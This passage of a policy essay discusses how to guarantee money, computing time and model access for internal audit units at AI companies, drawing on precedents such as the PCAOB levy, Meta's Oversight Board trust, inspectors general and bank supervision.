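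| Original request | The committee receives the audit head's request unchanged, and the company publishes the totals requested and approved | The White House omitted 16 of 27 initial requests from the fiscal 2019 budget |
| Floor | The unit gets at least last year's money, adjusted for rising pay and prices | The President twice proposed cutting the Justice Department office's budget to about $107 million |
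| Computing power and access | The unit has reserved time on current chips and standing access to models, logs and records | The Homeland Security Department revoked or denied its inspector general's access to at least eight databases |
| Hiring | The audit head can fill approved posts and hire contractors during a company-wide freeze | A freeze held up 32 hires at the EPA inspector general's office |
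| Changes during the year | Nobody can cut, delay or attach conditions to the resources without a recorded committee vote | OMB withheld at least $28 million from CIGIE |

Nobody has tested this whole package at an AI company. Publishing the original budget request would probably have the least effect, as it does for inspectors general, but it would work better if the audit head sent the request to the committee and management on the same day.

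The computing clause needs the most detail. OpenAI's pledge did not specify what period it covered or which teams' work counted. A charter could guarantee the unit a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter on hardware that can run the company's most capable model at normal speed, which would rule out a reservation made up of old chips. The company could use any hours the audit head released but could not count them as audit resources.

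The unit should have access to everything by default. Management could object if, say, giving an auditor a copy of the model's weights would create a security risk. The committee would then decide, and could let the auditor test the model in a secure room without copying it. The charter should also set a deadline for answering auditors' questions, perhaps five working days, because a slow answer can do as much damage as a refusal.

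The hiring clause should cover layoffs as well as freezes, because management could otherwise leave the budget alone and abolish the posts. The unit also needs its own recruiter, or at least a guaranteed share of a recruiter's time, so that the personnel department can't delay hiring by filling audit posts last.

The safest way to protect the unit's budget during the year is to release its money and chip-hours automatically at the start of each quarter, so that nobody could cut it off by withholding approval, as OMB did to CIGIE. The charter would require management to propose and explain any cut, the audit head to respond, and the minutes to record how each director voted. The committee could still approve a cut quickly if the company ran short of cash.

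### How large should the floor be?

A floor based on last year's budget could become too low in a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and $50 million on its audit unit, or 0.5% of its research spending. If research spending grows to $80 billion and the audit budget stays at $50 million, the budget still meets the floor every year but falls to about 0.06% of research spending.

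Keeping the share at 0.5% would raise the unit's budget to $100 million when research spending first doubles. That may be too much, because audit work doesn't necessarily double with research spending. A training run that costs twice as much may involve the same engineers and safety rules. But testing the resulting model could cost the auditors more.

The table continues the illustration. It assumes that salaries and other costs rise by 10% and that the unit's computing costs double.

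| Invented costs, in millions of dollars | First year | After research spending doubles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Computing power | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Outside experts and other costs | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Total | 50.0 | 65.8 |
| Share of research spending | 0.50% | 0.33% |

In this example, the unit needs about a third more money. If its budget stayed at $50 million and it kept all its staff and outside experts, it would have $8.2 million left for computing power that costs $24 million, so it could run only about a third of the tests it needed.

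It therefore makes sense to guarantee computing power separately from cash. The committee could decide which tests the unit must be able to run on each new model and reserve enough chip-hours for them. The allocation would grow when the tests needed more computing power, whatever happened to the rest of the budget.

The cash floor could start from last year's amount and rise with pay and prices. If research spending grew by more than, say, 25% in a year, the committee would have to review the budget and decide whether the unit needed more. This is less automatic than a percentage floor but harder to manipulate. A company could lower a percentage floor by reclassifying some research as infrastructure, much as Chicago's accounting choices lower its inspector general's minimum.

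The audit team might also come to need less money. Schuett notes that auditors can use AI in their own work, so a team might eventually check more with fewer people. The committee should then be free to approve a smaller budget, but only after the audit head has explained which audits the team could still do.

### Would the unit waste money or scarce chips?

A protected unit could waste money by commissioning expensive outside reviews that nobody reads or repeating tests that the safety team has already done well. The committee should examine the unit's achievements each year, and an outside assessor should review the unit from time to time. These checks deal with waste better than letting the executives under audit set the unit's budget.

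The cost would also be small for a leading AI company. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. An audit budget of $50 million a year would total $500 million over ten years, about 0.12% of that amount.

Computing power is harder to guarantee than money, because even a rich company can't always get more chips immediately. Reserving chips for auditors means researchers or customers have to do without them. The conflict will be worst just before a release, when the company is busiest and auditors most need to test the new model.

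Auditors can use fewer chips by sampling. They could repeat a random 5% of the safety tests, along with any whose results look suspicious. Sampling would not reveal that the safety team had forgotten an important test, but auditors can look for missing tests by reviewing the test plan, which needs hardly any chips. Governance audits and most system audits also need few chips.

The company could also take back most of the reserved chips between releases if it returned them to the unit by a fixed date before the next one. If management missed that date, the charter could require it to delay the release until the unit had finished its tests. This would give management a reason to return the chips on time. The committee should be able to vote to waive the delay, because auditors might use this power to hold up a release over minor problems.

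### Could founders override the charter?

A charter protects the unit from management only while the board supports it, and at some companies founders may have a lot of influence over the board.

Anthropic's planned structure shows how complicated this can be. According to its filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, will generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on other matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Chief executive Dario Amodei sits on the board, and president Daniela Amodei chairs it.

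Other shareholders therefore couldn't outvote the founders to restore an audit budget. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" like this one from some of its rules on independent directors, but still requires them to have an audit committee. The trust could offer better protection, because it can elect directors who value internal audit and remove those who don't.

But the trust's majority may not be secure. Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment to the board gave trust-appointed directors a majority. By October 7, 2026, however, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the board had split evenly over whether to cut the audit unit, the chief executive, who heads the management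 team under audit, could have decided the matter. The tie-breaking rule may not last, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its corporate charter again before selling shares to the public.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust itself. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they can if the employees join them. Many employees would presumably want to protect safety work, but those who own stock could lose money if an audit delayed a product.

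The resource charter could make an override harder by requiring a majority of trust-elected directors to approve any cut to the unit's resources or any amendment to the charter. It could also require the company to publish amendments 30 days before they take effect. The founders might still prevail, but employees, investors and regulators would have time to object.

Founder control can also help an audit unit. A founder who cares about safety can keep funding it for many years, even when other shareholders want to save money. But founder control becomes a danger when an audit concerns the founder's own decisions. If that founder also chooses most of the directors, the audit committee probably can't guarantee the unit's resources by itself.

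## Could an outside body pay for an AI company's audit unit?

An outside body could pay for an AI company's audit unit, which would make it harder for management to cut the unit's funding. But funding can still fall under existing versions of this arrangement. The US body that oversees company auditors gets most of its money from a compulsory charge on public companies, yet its budget fell by 9.4% in 2026 after pressure from the SEC, the securities regulator. Meta put money for its content oversight board into a trust and can't take it back, but it has since reduced its payments. Auditors with outside funding would also still need the company's agreement or a regulator's order to get access to an unreleased model.

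A regulator could instead require the company to pay for adequate auditing, as bank supervisors do. No AI law seems to give a regulator quite that power yet.

### An industry levy

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. Most of its money comes from the accounting support fee, a yearly charge on public companies and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities).

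The PCAOB first adopts a budget, and the total fee can't exceed the budgeted expenses that the law lets it recover. It then divides the fee between public companies and broker-dealers. Each public company pays in proportion to its average market value over the previous calendar year:

company's share = total fee for public companies × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies)

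PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* exempts companies worth $75 million or less. Investment companies, such as mutual funds, pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and the formula counts only a tenth of their value. Public companies' total share for 2026 is $280.3 million, so a company with 1% of the combined value would pay about $2.8 million.

A company has 60 days to dispute the arithmetic or the class the PCAOB put it in, but it can't refuse to pay because it dislikes the PCAOB's work. After 30 days it owes interest at 6% a year. More importantly, its auditor generally can't sign a clean opinion on its accounts until it has paid. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, unpaid interest alone is enough to block the opinion. A company that needs the opinion for an SEC filing can get a one-time exception of up to 15 business days. The Florida cities that refused to pay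 Palm Beach County's inspector general faced no such consequence, and some kept refusing for years.

### Who can cut the levy?

The companies that pay the fee can't easily use money to pressure the PCAOB, but the SEC can, because it must approve both the budget and the fee. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a process that began in March 2025, when the PCAOB sent the SEC its outlook for the following year. The SEC replied with guidance, reviewed a draft budget and sent a "passback" letter on November 26. The PCAOB adopted its budget on December 19, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026, three weeks into the budget year. The letter was late because of a government shutdown, which affected the PCAOB through the SEC even though the PCAOB gets no money from Congress.

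In July 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said he expected the SEC's budget review to consider the pay of PCAOB board members. In December, the PCAOB cut the chair's salary by 52% and the other members' by 42% (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). It also planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817. Its budget fell from $399.7 million to $362.1 million. The total fee fell further, by 18.4%, from $374.9 million the previous year (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*) to $306 million.

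The PCAOB has since adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That budget would be 12% below the one for 2025.

The SEC had some grounds for wanting a smaller budget. An outgoing board member, Christina Ho, pointed out that the PCAOB had underspent its budget by more than 7% a year on average since 2018, while the budget grew by about 40% between 2022 and 2025. Spending in 2025 was running about 6% below budget, so the 2026 budget was only about 4% less than what the PCAOB was spending. The salary cuts could still do damage. Another board member, Kara Stein, defended the PCAOB's legal power to match private-sector pay as essential to regulating a complex profession. An AI audit unit would need similar freedom to set pay.

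The SEC also appoints the PCAOB's members, so it chooses the people who ask for the money and then decides whether they get it. It has installed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). In August 2026 the PCAOB was restructuring several offices and planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its new leaders may have wanted these changes themselves, but it would be difficult to tell, because they owe their jobs to the SEC.

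Even OMB has some control over the PCAOB's budget. It treats the budget as subject to sequestration, the automatic spending cuts that Congress created in 2011. The PCAOB has to set aside 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, but it gets the money the following year, so sequestration mostly delays spending.

Congress came closer to ending the levy altogether. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). The merger was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill, so the close vote is little evidence of how much support it had. On June 19 the Senate parliamentarian decided that the merger needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority (Flook 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*), and it had no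 realistic chance of getting them.

The merger would have replaced the levy with annual appropriations and moved the cost from companies to taxpayers, according to *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?*, the law firm Cooley's summary of the arguments against it. Audit inspections would then have depended on Congress's annual funding decisions, as most inspectors general do. Atkins thought the SEC could do the PCAOB's work, but told Thomson Reuters it would need more funding.

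### Would a levy work for AI companies?

A levy on AI companies could pay for each company's audit unit, or for an outside body that inspects the units. The PCAOB is a precedent only for the outside body, because public companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

AI companies would be much harder to charge than public companies as a whole. Thousands of companies are subject to the PCAOB's rules, so no single company has much power over the PCAOB. An AI levy might cover only a handful. Suppose five companies each need an audit unit costing $50 million a year, for a total levy of $250 million. If the levy used the PCAOB's formula and one company accounted for half the group's value, that company would pay $125 million, of which $75 million would go to auditing its competitors. It would have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller levy.

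A simpler option would be to charge each company for its own unit and have an outside body set the amount. The company would still pay, but its managers couldn't reduce the amount.

Market value is also a poor basis for charging AI companies. Under the PCAOB's formula, companies without a public share price pay nothing, so private AI developers would be exempt. A company like Google, whose value depends heavily on advertising, would pay too much. Spending on computing power would probably track risk more closely, but the companies would have to report it honestly.

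The levy would also need a way to make companies pay. The PCAOB can rely on auditors to withhold their opinions from companies that haven't paid, but AI companies don't yet need anything like an audit opinion to sell their products. A law could bar a company from releasing a new model while it owed the levy. It should also send the money straight to the audit unit, so that nobody could hold it back as FHFA's director did.

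### A trust that the company can't take back

Meta's Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who make binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms. Meta pays for it through a separate trust. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million and explained that the board would submit a budget to the trust each year for approval and payment.

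The Oversight Board's trust was to have at least three individual trustees and a corporate trustee, according to Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019). Facebook ran the search for the first individual trustees. When Meta added $150 million in 2022, the Oversight Board explained that Meta can't take back money it has paid in, and that the trustees can spend it only on funding, managing and overseeing the board.

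| Date | Meta's commitment | Average per year |
|---|---|---:|
| December 2019 | $130 million for about six years | $22 million |
| July 2022 | $150 million for three years | $50 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years | $30 million or more |
| May 2026 | $13 million more, to keep the board running through 2028 | Unclear |

Meta significantly cut its funding for the Oversight Board in 2026 and signaled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Platformer's sources said Meta might stop paying after 2028. Platformer's report came out on April 2, judging by Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026).

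On May 28 the board announced the new money, which Reuters put at $13 million. In Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair welcomed it as securing operations through 2028. The sum is less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 minimum. The trust may already have held money for those years, so the $13 million alone doesn't show what the board's budget will be.

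The trust gave the board useful protection. Meta couldn't freeze the money during a dispute, the way OMB froze CIGIE's. If Meta stops paying after 2028, the board will have had more than two and a half years' warning, compared with about a month for FHFA's inspector general. That gives the board enough time to look for other support, and one option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body that would work for other platforms. But the trust protected only the money Meta had already paid. A board hoping for another payment may hesitate to make a decision Meta would hate, and outsiders would struggle to detect that hesitation.

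Meta can also give the board less to do. Platformer's sources said the company had recently referred fewer cases and policy questions. In May 2022 Meta withdrew a request for advice on content about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the board called "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). An AI audit unit with a large trust fund would likewise have less to do if it had no access to new models.

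An AI company could improve on Meta's arrangement by paying several years ahead. For example, it could put $250 million into a trust, enough to run an audit unit for five years at $50 million a year, and top the fund back up at the end of each year. If it missed the first top-up, the trust would still have $200 million, which would last four years at the same cost, or about three years and three months if costs rose by 10% a year. The trust should have to announce a missed payment immediately, so that people can object well before the money runs out.

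A trust could hold a contract for access to models and time on the company's secure chips, since it can't store either. The company would promise the trust a certain number of chip-hours each quarter, along with access to models and records, and the trustees could sue if it broke the promise. An ordinary audit unit can't realistically sue the company it belongs to. The trustees would have to be willing to go to court, so management shouldn't choose them. The company's independent directors could appoint the first trustees, who would then choose their own successors.

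### A regulator that can order more resources

US bank supervisors protect internal audit without paying for it. Under the basic safety standards of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a national bank should have an internal audit system with qualified staff and adequate testing for its size and risks. The standards don't set a minimum budget. Examiners judge whether the auditing is good enough, and the bank has to pay for it.

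If a bank falls short, the OCC can require it to submit, usually within 30 days, a plan for fixing the problem. If the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the OCC must order it to correct the problem and may restrict its growth.

Weak controls can lead to severe penalties. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management, and the restriction lasted until June 2025. The penalty wasn't specifically for underfunding internal audit, but a bank that could face such a penalty has little to gain by saving a few million dollars on auditors. The case also shows the limits of supervision, because Wells Fargo employees had opened unauthorized accounts for years before regulators acted.

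The EU comes closest to giving an AI regulator this kind of power. The AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the act, restrict the model's sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could perhaps treat an underfunded audit unit as evidence that a company is managing its risks badly, since the EU's code of practice calls for appropriate resources. But the code doesn't require an audit unit, so the Commission would struggle to order a company to hire 20 more auditors.

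California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. The law doesn't require any particular spending on audits, but if a company wrote its audit unit's minimum budget and chip-hours into its framework, the state could enforce that commitment. The company could later weaken the commitment, but it would have to publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The threat of penalties also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

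A law modeled on banking regulation could require large AI developers to have an audit unit and let the unit's head confidentially report a shortage of resources to the regulator. The regulator could then demand a plan and, if the company didn't fix the shortage, delay the company's next major release. It could also order the company to give the unit chips and access, which neither a levy nor a trust can do alone.

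This would work only if the regulator employed people who could tell a real shortage from an audit head's request for more than the unit needed. An inexperienced regulator might reward companies for hiring more auditors and producing more paperwork, with little effect on safety. A regulator that wanted to help the industry could also decide that almost any budget was adequate.

### How could companies pay outside assessors?

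Outside assessors can check an audit unit's work and supply skills it lacks. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, publicly launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI wants such assessments to become universal. According to Fortune (2026), it aims to stop AI companies from grading "their own homework". AVERI does not conduct audits itself.

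In *The Launch of AVERI*, cofounder Brundage introduced *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper written with coauthors at dozens of organizations. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside auditors now usually see only what any customer can reach over the internet. A higher fee would pay for more tests of the public product, but it wouldn't let auditors inspect the company's internal controls.

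The paper also proposes that auditors disclose conflicts of interest and accept financial restrictions, according to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*. Such rules can, for example, stop an assessor from owning the company's shares. But the assessment fee can itself create a conflict if the company chooses the assessor and negotiates the price, because a harsh assessor may lose the next contract.

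A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

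AI companies could pay into a similar pool, which would assign assessors and set their fees. It would need a different fixed fee for each of the four levels of assurance, because an AI assessment is much less standardized than a pollution reading. Fixed fees would also tempt assessors to do as little as possible, so the pool should pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, since few firms have the necessary skills and some will already work for a competitor. The pool could let a company reject one proposed assessor for a stated reason, but not choose the replacement.

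Insurers and business customers could require assessments even without a new law, according to The Decoder. An insurer has good reason to choose a careful assessor because it may have to pay for problems the assessor misses, but only up to the policy limit. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage and the policy covered $1 billion, the insurer would bear only 1% of the loss and would have much less reason than the public to pay for tests that might prevent the accident.

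Donations are another possible source of money. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. That is enough for a research institute but only about 2% of what the PCAOB plans to spend in 2027. Employees who own shares in these companies can also have a conflict of interest. But unlike company funding, their donations can't be withdrawn by management after a critical report.

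### Would the unit still be internal?

An audit unit funded from outside can still be internal audit if it works for the company's board. The board or its audit committee would approve the audit plan, receive the findings and decide on the audit head's appointment. Companies already outsource internal audit to other firms, so auditors don't have to be on the company's payroll for their work to count as internal.

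The outside body would change the unit's role if it also chose the audits, hired the auditors or received all their reports. The auditors would then be more like bank examiners who have desks at a large bank but work for its regulator. That might be better for the public, but engineers may be less willing to describe a mistake to someone who will pass it on to a regulator. The board would still need its own auditors to find problems early.

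An outside payer could receive a limited set of facts, such as how much the unit spent, how many posts were vacant, how many chip-hours it received and how often managers refused its requests. An outside assessor could check these figures each year. The payer could then tell, without reading the confidential findings, whether its money was producing audits.

The payer shouldn't be able to punish the unit for those audits either. A levy or trust could set the budget for three years at a time, on dates unrelated to the unit's reports, and allow cuts during that period only for fraud or serious waste. If the same body both set the budget and chose the audit head, as the SEC does with the PCAOB's budget and members, it could get around this rule by appointing someone who would ask for less.
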